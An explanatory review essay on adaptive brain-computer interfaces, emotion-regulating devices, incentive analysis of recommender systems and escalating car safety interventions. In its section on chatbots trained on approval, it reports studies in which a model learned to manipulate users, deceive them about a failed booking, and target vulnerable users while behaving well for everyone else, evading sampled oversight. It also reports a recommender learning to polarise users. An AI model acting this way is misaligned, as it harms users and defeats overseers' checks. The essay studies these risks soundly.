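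Prinzel and colleagues had also corrected a flaw in the loop. The older version responded only to whether the index was rising or falling, so it might automate the task for a sleepy operator who had become slightly less sleepy. The new version compared the index with the operator's own baseline. The group whose own EEG drove the switching made smaller tracking errors than either of the other groups and rated the work as less demanding, which suggests that the timing of the switches mattered as well as their number.

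In 2006, Bailey and colleagues reported a less encouraging result. Their participants also had to manage fuel tanks and watch for faults, and those whose EEG controlled the tracking task did not perform significantly better than their yoked partners or report a lower workload. EEG control did seem to help people inclined to over-trust automation keep track of the instruments. The groups were too small and the tasks too different for the two studies to establish how much the brain signal adds.

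Bailey and colleagues then let new participants choose when to automate the tracking task, which they did for ten seconds at a time by pressing the space bar. These participants rated their workload at 73.5 on a standard scale, against 60.5 for yoked partners who received the same breaks without choosing them, and they managed the fuel less accurately. Deciding when to ask for help apparently added to their workload, which is an argument for letting a machine decide, at least when the operator is already busy.

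### A game that adjusts itself

Engineers call a system like NASA's a passive brain-computer interface because it responds to brain activity that the user does not produce on purpose. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures* (Ewing, Fairclough and Gilleade, 2016) describes one that changed the speed of the falling blocks in Tetris to keep the player absorbed.

Ewing and colleagues first checked their markers on 20 players at three speeds. Theta power at the front of the head rose from the slow game to the fast one, then dropped at a speed so high that players completed under 3 per cent of the possible rows. The researchers interpreted the rise as effort and the drop as giving up. Alpha power in the upper part of its band fell steadily as the game got harder. Using both signals, the system treated low effort in an easy game as boredom and sped up the blocks, and it treated low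 effort in a hard game as overload and slowed them down.

In Ewing and colleagues' system, more theta counts as more effort, but in NASA's it lowers the engagement index. The different electrode positions may explain this, but the contrast still shows that a brain rhythm is hard to interpret without a theory of what it measures. Ewing and colleagues avoided the centre of the scalp, where activity from hand movements might contaminate the signal, whereas NASA's system had one of its four electrodes there.

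Ten people then played four versions of the game. Three were adaptive and differed in how far the signals had to move before the speed changed. In the fourth, players controlled the difficulty themselves by calling out "higher" or "lower". Players chose an average difficulty of 3.3 out of 10 in this manual version, while the adaptive versions averaged 1.9, 2.4 and 3.8, so none matched what the players preferred. Players tended to find the manual version the most immersive, although the difference was not statistically significant. Having control may itself have made the game more absorbing.

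The most sensitive version of the game kept detecting overload even though its blocks were falling slowly. Ewing and colleagues suspect that the signals indicated low effort and little mental processing. If so, the game was slowing down for people who were closer to boredom than to overload, and making them more bored. When a system mistakes a state for its opposite, its negative feedback becomes positive feedback, which amplifies the state instead of correcting it.

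### How good are these systems now?

Kulkarni and Kuber's review suggests that adaptation is still crude. Most of the 27 systems switched between two levels, and only four made graded adjustments. All 27 responded only after a state had set in. The median study had 20 participants, and about three-quarters of the studies took place entirely in laboratories.

One of these studies, *Dynamic Threshold Selection for a Biocybernetic Loop in an Adaptive Video Game* (Labonte-Lemoyne, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2018), tried to improve an adaptive game by using a second signal to adjust its thresholds as players tired or learned. According to Kulkarni and Kuber, the moving thresholds worked no better than fixed ones, and players reported more negative effects with the adaptive system. The reviewers suggest that abrupt switching may disrupt people more than it helps them.

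They also conclude that none of the 27 studies clearly separated the benefit of adaptation from a placebo effect. In one, all 24 participants received fake feedback about their brain activity and improved anyway. The full record is somewhat better, because the 27 exclude Prinzel and colleagues' yoked experiment, though they also exclude Bailey and colleagues' null result. Mourad (2026), in *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a proposal without new data, cites more promising results, including improved performance in realistic air traffic control. Systems of this kind can evidently help, but the typical one has not been shown to do so.

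Accuracy figures can make drowsiness monitors look more dependable than they are. A monitor might correctly classify 90 per cent of drowsy moments and 90 per cent of alert ones. If the driver is drowsy 5 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 checks it would catch 45 of the 50 drowsy moments but also flag 95 of the 950 alert ones. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms.

Performance also drops when a system is used on someone new. Kulkarni and Kuber cite a classifier that combined EEG with a measure of blood oxygen in the brain. On a metric that penalises both misses and false alarms, it scored 99 per cent for people whose data it had been trained on and 65 per cent for others. Mourad adds that the signs of workload and fatigue change from day to day in the same person.

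A needless chime does little harm, but some systems intervene more forcefully. One in the review applied electrical stimulation through the scalp when it classified attention as flagging, and it did so at the wrong moment in about 11 per cent of trials. Even a correct reading may not prevent harm. Another system identified the right moments to stimulate people during sleep, but the memory of the most able participants got worse.

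### Being read without choosing to be

A passive brain-computer interface takes its input from brain activity that the user may not notice and can hardly suppress. The user may have agreed to wear the sensor cap, but does not choose to send each signal. Someone using a recommender has more control over its input, because they can stop clicking if they dislike its suggestions.

This also makes it harder for the operator to object. Suppose a pilot's engagement index falls because she is calmly planning a difficult approach. The loop switches off the automation and gives her the tracking task just when she needs to concentrate on planning. She could correct a friend who misread her face in the same way, but she has no way to give the loop her good reason for keeping the automation on. Only a change in her brain activity will bring it back. Within this task, that is control in the strict sense,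 however brief.

Users often will not know there is anything to correct. Ewing and colleagues made the speed changes small and did not display them, because players in early tests preferred it that way. That is a sensible choice for a game, since constant notices would spoil it, but a player whose blocks slow down cannot tell whether the cause was boredom, overload or a loose electrode.

Steinert and Friedrich (2019), in *Wired Emotions*, argue that users of interfaces that read emotion should at least be able to understand what the system does and why, and they think a veto is worth considering. Bailey and colleagues' finding about workload doesn't count strongly against a veto. Their participants had to start the automation every time, whereas a pilot with a cancel button would need to act only when the system made a mistake, though she would still have to notice it.

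Steinert and Friedrich also worry about mental integrity, by which they mean a person's control over their own mental states and brain data. Monitoring alone can threaten it by exposing a feeling that a person would rather keep private, and the threat is greater when the observer has power over that person, as an employer does.

### Letting a machine regulate a mood

An affective brain-computer interface detects emotions or moods, and some are also designed to change them. Steinert and Friedrich describe a system that read people's emotional state and played music to move them from neutral to happy, or from excited to calm. Deep brain stimulation acts on the brain directly by sending electrical pulses through implanted electrodes, and a closed-loop version adjusts the pulses in response to the brain activity it records.

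Steinert and Friedrich write that when a closed loop regulates emotion, "the machine, and not the user, does the regulating". They think this matters because people are partly responsible for their emotions. Someone who notices that they are angry can ask whether the anger is justified, and then calm down or act on it. If a device removes the anger first, they may never ask. The user may also be unable to tell whether a feeling is their own or produced by the device, which could be distressing in itself. Some patients who received deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease have said things like "I feel like a robot".

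Such a device can also give people back abilities they had lost. Steinert and Friedrich accept that feedback about emotions may help users to control them. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) distinguishes three levels of autonomy. Operational autonomy is choosing how to reach a given goal, and strategic autonomy is choosing or reordering goals within a larger plan. Moral autonomy is recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting, which Richter thinks no machine can do. Richter argues that patients may delegate operational and strategic choices to a device if doing so preserves or increases their own autonomy. For strategic choices, they must also be able to understand, challenge and interrupt what the device does.

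The principle works well for a paralysed patient who can talk to people again because an interface helps select letters. It also fits a device that prevents epileptic seizures without asking each time, since a seizure would take away far more control than the device does. A device that only warned of seizures would give the patient more say, but the patient would have to react correctly to every warning. Richter would let the device act when there is no time to deliberate and let the patient override it when there is.

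Moods are harder for an implant to regulate than seizures. Richter discusses a fictional patient, Cora, whose implant treats her depression by adjusting itself to her brain activity. At a funeral, sadness is appropriate, but the implant detects only the sadness. It could ask Cora before each adjustment, though Richter concedes that this would be impractical several times a day. More data would not fully solve the problem, because the right mood depends on what is happening and what the person makes of it, whereas almost nobody wants a seizure. Cora also has to judge whether the implant is working while it alters her mood, which may affect her judgment.

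Stimulation from an implant put a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease into a lasting manic state that medication could not control. His doctors considered him incompetent to give consent while the device was on, so a treatment he had freely accepted had removed his capacity to decide whether to continue it. Patients could leave instructions in advance for such a situation, and Richter supports this for an untreatable mania. But if only the patient's personality had changed, Richter thinks that removing the implant against their present wishes would be too intrusive, even if they had asked for it beforehand. This protects the patient as they are now, although the device helped make them that way.

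There is little evidence on how often such changes happen. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 66 clinical studies, mostly of treatments for epilepsy, tremor and Parkinson's disease. Every study that used a quality-of-life scale reported a significant improvement. None of the 66 evaluated effects on patients' identity, and only one included a dedicated assessment of ethical issues. The benefits are therefore better documented than the harms that worry philosophers, partly because few researchers have looked for those harms.

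### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

The Act's preamble counts happiness, anger and shame among the emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. The ban therefore covers a camera that checks whether a shop assistant is cheerful, but not one that checks whether a lorry driver is falling asleep. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, and an employer cannot use it to justify monitoring the general stress levels of staff. The Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices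 and typing patterns, so it does not cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails.

Neither of the preamble's lists includes attention or mental workload, so the status of an engagement index is less clear. The safety exception would probably cover its use on a flight deck anyway. An employer who wanted to measure the engagement of office staff could not rely on that exception.

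## What the system is built to achieve

A camera that detects boredom could help a maths tutor decide when to set harder problems, or help a video site decide when to switch to something more lurid. The two systems use the same signal but have different objectives, the quantities their software is designed to maximise. Some computer scientists think the objective determines whether a system's influence is acceptable.

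Suppose a video site recommends a documentary about fishing, and a viewer gives up eating fish. If the site picked the film because the viewer likes the sea, and it gains nothing from the change in diet, the change is a side effect. If it picked the film because people who have given up fish click more predictably on the next video, the change is a means to the site's goal. The viewer sees the same film in both cases. But if the film had not changed the viewer's diet, the site would gain from trying again with another film only in the second case.

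### Finding an incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, made this distinction precise with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams consist of nodes connected by arrows. Each arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. A square node stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its utility (the score it tries to maximise), and circles for other relevant facts, such as the user's opinions. Arrows into the square show what the system can observe before it decides.

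One of their examples is a recommender that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. Its diagram contains these paths:

- original opinions → model of those opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks

Because of the last path, the recommender may be able to score better by changing the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Write *U* for the system's score, *X* for the variable in question, *o* for what the system observes and *d* for some decision it could make. *U* with the subscript *X_d* is the score the system would get if *X* took the value that *d* would give it, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal way of choosing,

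E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining two copies of the system's decision. One affects the world only through *X*, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the score, the system has an incentive to control *X*.

Suppose a site can start a reader's day with either angry posts or calm ones. The angry posts get 2 clicks and leave the reader agitated, which leads to 4 more clicks before bed. The calm posts get 3 clicks and leave the reader settled, which leads to only 1 more.

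| Posts shown | Clicks on the posts | Later clicks | Total | Total if the reader stays settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Calm | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The site does best with the angry posts, which bring 6 clicks. If the reader saw the same posts but was in the mood that the calm posts would have produced, the site would get only 3 clicks. Half of the clicks therefore depend on the reader's agitation, so the site has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's mood.

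Often nobody knows these numbers, but the diagram alone can show whether an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that an incentive on *X* is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. If there is such a path, at least some choices of numbers will create the incentive. The influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not, because the posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them. The viewer's diet in the fishing example is not on such a path either, as long as it has no effect on the site's earnings.

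Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the example, if the reader starts the day settled, the site now maximises the last column of the table and picks the calm posts. The posts still affect the reader's mood, but that effect no longer increases the reward. The site is still rewarded for choosing posts that the reader would have liked anyway, so it remains useful.

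The test shows whether an incentive exists but not how large it is, so an incentive worth half of a site's revenue looks the same in the diagram as one worth a single click a year.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

The concern is greatest for recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Such a recommender can learn to give up clicks now for more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this danger user tampering. By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

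Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether this would happen. In each run, the software made 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the others. They also assumed, loosely based on studies of social media, that showing partisan users an article from the opposing side would raise their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75 per cent.

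The recommender loses an average of 0.3 clicks each time it shows this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one. If seven such articles pushed the user all the way to the 75 per cent limit, the recommender would lose about two clicks, but fifteen left-wing articles shown afterwards would get about five more clicks than they would have before.

The software found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the run testing their tastes, then showed mostly right-wing articles, and showed mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists lacked the weakness, and it gave them what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users whose profiles were not used in training.

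Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much cruder recommender, which chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It got about as many clicks as the learning recommender, perhaps partly because its random choices happened to polarise some users. But the learning recommender kept returning to the manipulative strategy when they retrained it. A company comparing the two only on clicks would have had little reason to notice this difference.

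The result shows that a standard learning method can find and use a weakness in simulated users without being instructed to. It provides little evidence about how easily real people become polarised, because Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that weakness into the simulation.

They also doubt that Everitt and colleagues' remedy is practical. If a user becomes interested in politics independently of the site, a recommender that relies on the user's original opinions will keep showing too little politics. To serve this user well, the model would have to follow changes the user made independently and ignore changes the site caused, which requires a baseline for what the user would have wanted without the site.

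### Taking opinions off the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general version of the remedy. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political beliefs are an example. Few people would want a company to write down the correct ones and reward its software for spreading them. Farquhar and colleagues would instead remove any reward for changing them, in three steps:

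1. The designers decide which variables are delicate.
2. They estimate how those variables would develop under some default behaviour, such as random recommendations.
3. They score each action as though the delicate variables had followed that default course, while letting everything else respond to the action.

The resulting score is a path-specific objective, because it counts an action's effects along some paths and ignores those along others. Everitt and colleagues' predicted clicks are a special case, in which the default is that opinions stay as they were.

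Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a software agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short route as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route.

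If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the agent adapts to circumstances without causing them. But its objective gives it no reason to help the person get out, so an agent that does not use people as means may still be indifferent to what happens to them.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The users became more interested in whatever they saw, and visited the site more often if they liked its suggestions. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the system try to increase loyalty to the site, because a site may reasonably win loyalty with good service. The path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably affecting loyalty.

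The simulated users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were completely random, because the users grew to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused faster drift than random ones, since an accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics.

Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if their preferences are "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to change for the worse without a deliberate push. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people face influences from many directions. But they add that if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them, a recommender can radicalise them just by showing them what interests them.

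### When the influence is in the training data

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raised a different problem, the source of the predicted clicks. Everitt and Farquhar were co-authors, so this is partly a criticism of their own earlier work.

Suppose the site with the angry posts adopts the remedy and trains its model on past records, which show 6 clicks on days that began with angry posts and 4 on days that began with calm ones. The model learns to predict these numbers, so the site keeps choosing angry posts. Its reward no longer depends on how today's posts affect today's reader, so the diagram has no path through influenced opinions. But the model's predictions reflect the extra clicks that came from agitating earlier readers, and the site still gains clicks by agitating its readers.

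Kenton and colleagues propose asking whether a system would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. If angry posts had made people put down their phones, the records would have shown fewer clicks and the site would have learned to avoid such posts. The site's choice of posts therefore depends on how they influence people. Kenton and colleagues count this as goal-directed influence, even though the diagram shows no incentive.

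Everitt and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They said that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the effects of earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict the response to each post on its own. The remedy may work if designers follow that advice, but the diagram looks the same whether they do or not. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such a diagram is reliable only if the rules linking its other variables do not adapt to one another.

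The test proposed by Kenton and colleagues also affects where an auditor should look. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a recommender may follow fixed rules once released, while the company retrains it every week on the latest clicks. An auditor who examined only one week's software would miss the retraining process, which is the part of the system that adapts to people.

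### Users' instructions and easier goals

An assistant that follows instructions may do better on its objective by changing the instructions, just as a recommender may by changing opinions. In *User maximization*, a short wiki entry on AI alignment, Yudkowsky (2016) considers an AI that chooses its actions to maximise the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable that the AI can affect, it can raise this probability by getting the user to ask for something easier. Yudkowsky's rule is to treat the instructions as a constant outside the quantity that the AI maximises.

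A fitness app might earn a reward each day the wearer meets a step goal. It can earn more by encouraging the wearer to walk, or by persuading them to lower their goal from 10,000 steps to 3,000. To follow Yudkowsky's rule, the developers would score the app's advice against the goal the wearer had already set.

A goal that can never change creates another problem, because a wearer who sprains an ankle needs to be able to lower it. The app should accept a new goal but gain nothing from having caused the change. This is harder to arrange if the app plans ahead, since talking the wearer into a lower goal tonight would make the goal easier to meet every day after that. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* makes the broader point that an advanced AI whose goal depends on steps involving its users has, by default, an incentive to "optimize" the users as well.

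### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers train many chatbots by rewarding replies that people rate highly. A reply affects what the person believes and how they feel, which in turn affects the rating. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without constraints on their behaviour, such systems probably have an incentive to win approval by any means, including manipulation. For example, authoritative language can lead people to approve a wrong answer.

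One proposed safeguard gives the person a second AI that points out errors and warns of manipulation. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* explains that this may make deception harder, but the person's preferences still lie on the causal path from the system's actions to its reward, so the system still has an incentive to influence them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. They repeatedly retrained it on approval and disapproval from users simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and it agreed with political views however extreme they were.

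In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel because of the weather.

Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy conversations so that only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their background that they were gullible or overdependent. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and continued to give everyone else suitable advice. Anyone who checked a random sample would have seen mostly good conversations.

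The obvious fixes did not work well. Mixing in safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no substantial rise in either.

The experiment used simulated users and a model that was small even for 2024. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated feedback does not represent most people's, but argue that a small minority of exploitable users would be enough. That seems right about the incentive, but real vulnerable users may be harder to recognise, since the researchers planted hints of vulnerability in the simulated users' descriptions.

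Later work shows that approval is still a flawed objective. Developers often train a reward model, a program that predicts people's ratings, and use its scores to train the chatbot. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available. The models still had problems with answer length, overconfidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They also favoured the styles of particular chatbots, and the order of the answers affected their scores. If a reward model scores flattery higher, training can make a chatbot more flattering, even if no designer wanted that.

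Many developers repeatedly retrain their models on new user feedback, and OpenAI's 2025 disclosures about sycophancy had already drawn attention to the risks. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that this feedback could also let some users influence the replies others receive. Ordinary users who could only rate a model's replies could get it to spread false information with a small amount of malicious feedback. Other people's ratings may therefore affect the replies given to a user who never rates anything.

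These two studies concern flaws in the reward and attacks on it. They do not test whether a chatbot trained on real people's approval would single out the vulnerable ones, as the 2024 model did with simulated users.

### The teacher's objection

A good teacher has to care what pupils end up believing. Similarly, if a maths app is rewarded when a pupil passes a test on fractions, it has an instrumental control incentive on the pupil's understanding, because its lessons affect the reward by changing what the pupil understands. An app that helps people stop smoking has the same kind of incentive on their cravings, and so does a car on its driver's alertness if its reward depends on keeping the driver awake.

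Everitt and colleagues' remedy would make no sense for the maths app. The app would earn a reward for the answers that a model predicted from the pupil's original understanding. No lesson could change that prediction, so the app would have no reason to teach. Indifference to what people come to believe is therefore the wrong general rule for systems that influence them.

Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial answer by asking for indifference only about delicate variables. A designer could let the system pursue its objective through the pupil's understanding of fractions but not through the pupil's political views. But someone has to decide which variables are delicate, and they call this a complicated ethical decision. Fractions and party loyalty are easy to classify, but a pupil's understanding of an empire's history is harder, since a pupil who understands it better may well come to different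 political conclusions.

The same approach could distinguish between ways of teaching. An app might raise a pupil's scores by explaining fractions clearly, or by making the pupil anxious about disappointing it. If the designers treated the pupil's anxiety as delicate, the app would gain nothing by causing it. This works only to the extent that the designers can separate the two effects, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. For example, a little worry before a test may be part of how a pupil learns.

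A good teacher resembles Ana's honest friend, who would drop a conclusion if Ana had a good reason against it. Such a teacher has an incentive to affect the pupil's beliefs but no fixed target for them. Software can imitate this only if it can recognise a good argument. Rewarding it for test scores does not give it that ability, because it gets the same reward for a pupil who has memorised the answers as for one who understands them.

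The incentive test is therefore more useful for ruling out a reason to steer people than for condemning a system that has one. If the diagram is accurate, nothing outside it adapts to users' reactions, and no path runs through their opinions, then the system gains nothing by steering those opinions. Designers can establish this before anyone uses the product. Users' opinions may still change, as the random recommendations showed.

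A system may gain from steering people if its reward depends on their state of mind, but it may lack the power to do so, as with a chime that a driver can ignore. The people may also have asked to be steered. A site that profits from agitated readers and a car system rewarded for keeping drivers awake both depend on someone's state of mind. Most drivers would endorse the car's target if they knew about it, but few readers would endorse the site's.

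## Warnings, limits and takeovers

A system's power over an operator depends largely on what it can do to the machine they are running. Car speed is a good test case because engineers have built most of the possible designs, from a chime that the driver can ignore to a throttle that the car controls.

### Seven steps

The steps below run from the least forceful to the most. The last two columns apply Smids's two checks for voluntary action.

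| Step | What the car does about speeding | Is the driver free from control? | Does the driver slow down intentionally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Displays the speed limit | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Warning | Chimes once above the limit | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Repeated alarm | Chimes until the speed drops | Yes, if the driver can bear the noise or silence it | Yes |
| 4. Resistance | Makes the accelerator push back | Yes, if a firm push overcomes it | Usually |
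| 5. Limit with override | Holds the car to the limit until the driver cancels | Yes, if the driver knows how to cancel | Not always |
| 6. Limit without override | Never exceeds the limit | No | No |
| 7. Takeover | Brakes or steers by itself | No | No |

Either of the two conditions can fail without the other. Under a limit with an override, a driver may rest a foot on the pedal and never notice that the car would otherwise be doing 58 in a 50 zone. The limit does not control this driver, who could cancel it at any time, but the driver did not decide to slow down. An interlock stops a car from starting until the driver has done something, such as fastening a seat belt. A driver who fastens the belt to start the engine acts on purpose, but may have no other acceptable way to get to work.

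Whether the user chose the control in advance also matters. A driver who knows they tend to speed and orders a limiter without an override has voluntarily accepted the sixth step, much as the runner with the coaching app agreed to lose a deposit.

Stronger intervention can be less irritating than a warning. In ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020), a policy briefing on research at the University of Leeds, drivers rated direct control of the car's speed as the most acceptable design. They found sound warnings and a vibrating pedal annoying, although both leave the speed to the driver. This may be because a limiter works quietly, whereas an alarm continues until the driver slows down.

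### The interlock that drivers defeated

The design theorist Donald Norman calls a design a "forcing function" if it prevents people from taking the next step until they have done something else. Interlocks are one kind. He also describes lock-ins, which prevent people from stopping something too early, and lock-outs, which keep them away from something dangerous. Architectures of Control in Design's *Everyday things & persuasive technology* quotes Norman's warning that "it isn't easy to force unwanted behaviour onto people". Norman advises designers to consider whether people will disable the device, and to make sure it can distinguish legitimate violations from illegitimate ones.

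Norman's example is the American seat-belt interlock. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes its history. From January 1972, most new cars had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in the front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it to keep it pulled out. In August 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required that new cars not start until the front belts were extended or latched.

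The agency had done little testing. In its one study, which used rental cars, drivers wore belts on 23 per cent of trips in cars with no system, about 50 per cent with buzzers and 56 per cent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzers and the interlock was not significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Another study found that buzzers had no significant effect in privately owned cars, perhaps because people are more willing to tamper with a car they own.

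On the road, the interlock initially worked much better than the buzzer. A survey of 19 cities found belt use of about 28 per cent in 1973 cars with buzzers and 67 per cent in 1974 cars with interlocks. If the two groups of drivers were otherwise similar, the interlock persuaded or forced a little over half of those who would have gone unbelted to wear belts. The rest got around it, and belt use fell as more motorists disconnected the device, giving themselves an override that the design had not provided.

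The interlock also failed Norman's test of legitimate violations, because a driver could not idle the engine or move the car slowly without fastening the belt. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring either interlocks or continuous buzzers. The agency settled for a reminder of four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect on belt use. At the Phoenix airport, 13.1 per cent of drivers wore belts in rental cars with an eight-second reminder and 12.8 per cent in cars with none.

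Belt use reached 75 per cent nationally by the early 2000s, mostly because of state laws and well-publicised policing. Fines also put pressure on drivers, but unlike the interlock, they let a driver risk the penalty on a particular trip and explain the reason to a court afterwards.

### What drivers do with an override

In *Analysing intelligent speed adaptation benefits*, Carsten divides speed assistance into three types. Advisory systems warn the driver, voluntary ones hold the car to the speed limit unless the driver overrides them, and mandatory ones make speeding impossible. British researchers tested the voluntary type in field trials, and Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007) combined the results in *Overall Field Trial Results*. About 80 people each drove a modified car for around six months, with the limiter active for the middle four. Carsten reports that on roads with a 70 mph limit,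 the system made no real difference to slower driving but reduced very fast driving.

When Lai and Carsten later analysed the speeds, they found that the drivers who stood to gain most in safety tended to override the system, so it did less for them. An override lets a driver with a good reason go faster, but the car cannot distinguish that driver from an impatient one. Removing the override might not be practical, at least at first. Davis (2024), in *Acceptance of Intelligent Speed Adaptation to UK vehicles*, concludes from the research that public acceptance before any requirement and the ability to override both matter.

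Drivers also switch off systems that bother them. Researchers from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked nearly a thousand cars at dealerships and found front crash prevention switched on in 93 per cent of them, but lane-keeping systems in only about half. A likely reason is that a lane-keeping system may beep or tug at the wheel several times on an ordinary trip, while crash prevention rarely intervenes.

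In 2017, Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues described a study of fatigue warnings in an Australian trucking fleet. Cameras tracked the drivers' eyelids over three successive periods. In the first, the system recorded fatigue events silently. In the second, it responded to them with a sound and a vibration in the cab, and in the third, the employer was also told about each event as it happened. Compared with the silent period, fatigue events fell by 66 per cent with the warnings alone and by 95 per cent when the employer was also told.

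The fleet did not assign drivers to the conditions at random, and the study counted signs of fatigue rather than crashes. One of the researchers also worked for a company that makes such cameras. Still, ranking systems by what they do to the vehicle does not account well for the last result, because the warning in the cab stayed the same while the consequences of ignoring it changed. Whether a driver can refuse that arrangement depends on the terms of the job.

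### Who has the last word

In adaptive automation, the system decides when to shift a task between the operator and the machine, whereas in adaptable automation the operator decides. NASA's engagement loop was adaptive. In the adaptable version, participants pressed the space bar to get a break from tracking, and the extra decisions seemed to add to their workload.

Deciding when control shifts is different from having final authority over the shift. *The Ethics of Automation*, a National Academies forum report, describes three arrangements for controlling unmanned military vehicles. Under direct control, the operator runs the vehicle. Under management by consent, the system makes a decision and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, the system starts acting on its decision, and the operator can override it.

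Management by consent and management by exception both leave the final decision to a person, and they work much the same way while that person is awake and has time to respond. If the operator does not respond, the machine does nothing under management by consent but goes ahead under management by exception. A system that waits for approval therefore cannot help if a driver has fainted or a collision is half a second away.

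The F-16 fighter has a system that predicts the aircraft's path. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. It waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so it seldom interferes with deliberate low flying, and the pilot can override it. In 2016 the US Air Force released footage in which it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The system has strong authority over the aircraft, but only for a few seconds and for a goal that virtually every pilot shares.

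The same reasoning gives less support to a machine that overrules someone who is awake and objecting. A drunk driver may be sure that they are fit to drive. One can argue that alcohol has impaired their judgment, but that argument depends on the machine having correctly detected that they are drunk.

A right to override can also be less useful than it appears. At the forum, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, said that "it is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong." A doctor who rejects a program's correct diagnosis will have to explain why, while one who accepts a wrong diagnosis may find the mistake easier to defend. Operators who expect this may defer to the machine even when they have good reasons not to.

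### What new cars must have

The European Union's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, relies mostly on warnings. Every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 must have a drowsiness warning and intelligent speed assistance, and since July 2026 a distraction warning as well. The drowsiness warning must work above 70 km/h. The distraction system follows the driver's gaze and must react when the driver has looked away from the road, for example down at a phone, for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h or six seconds at lower speeds.

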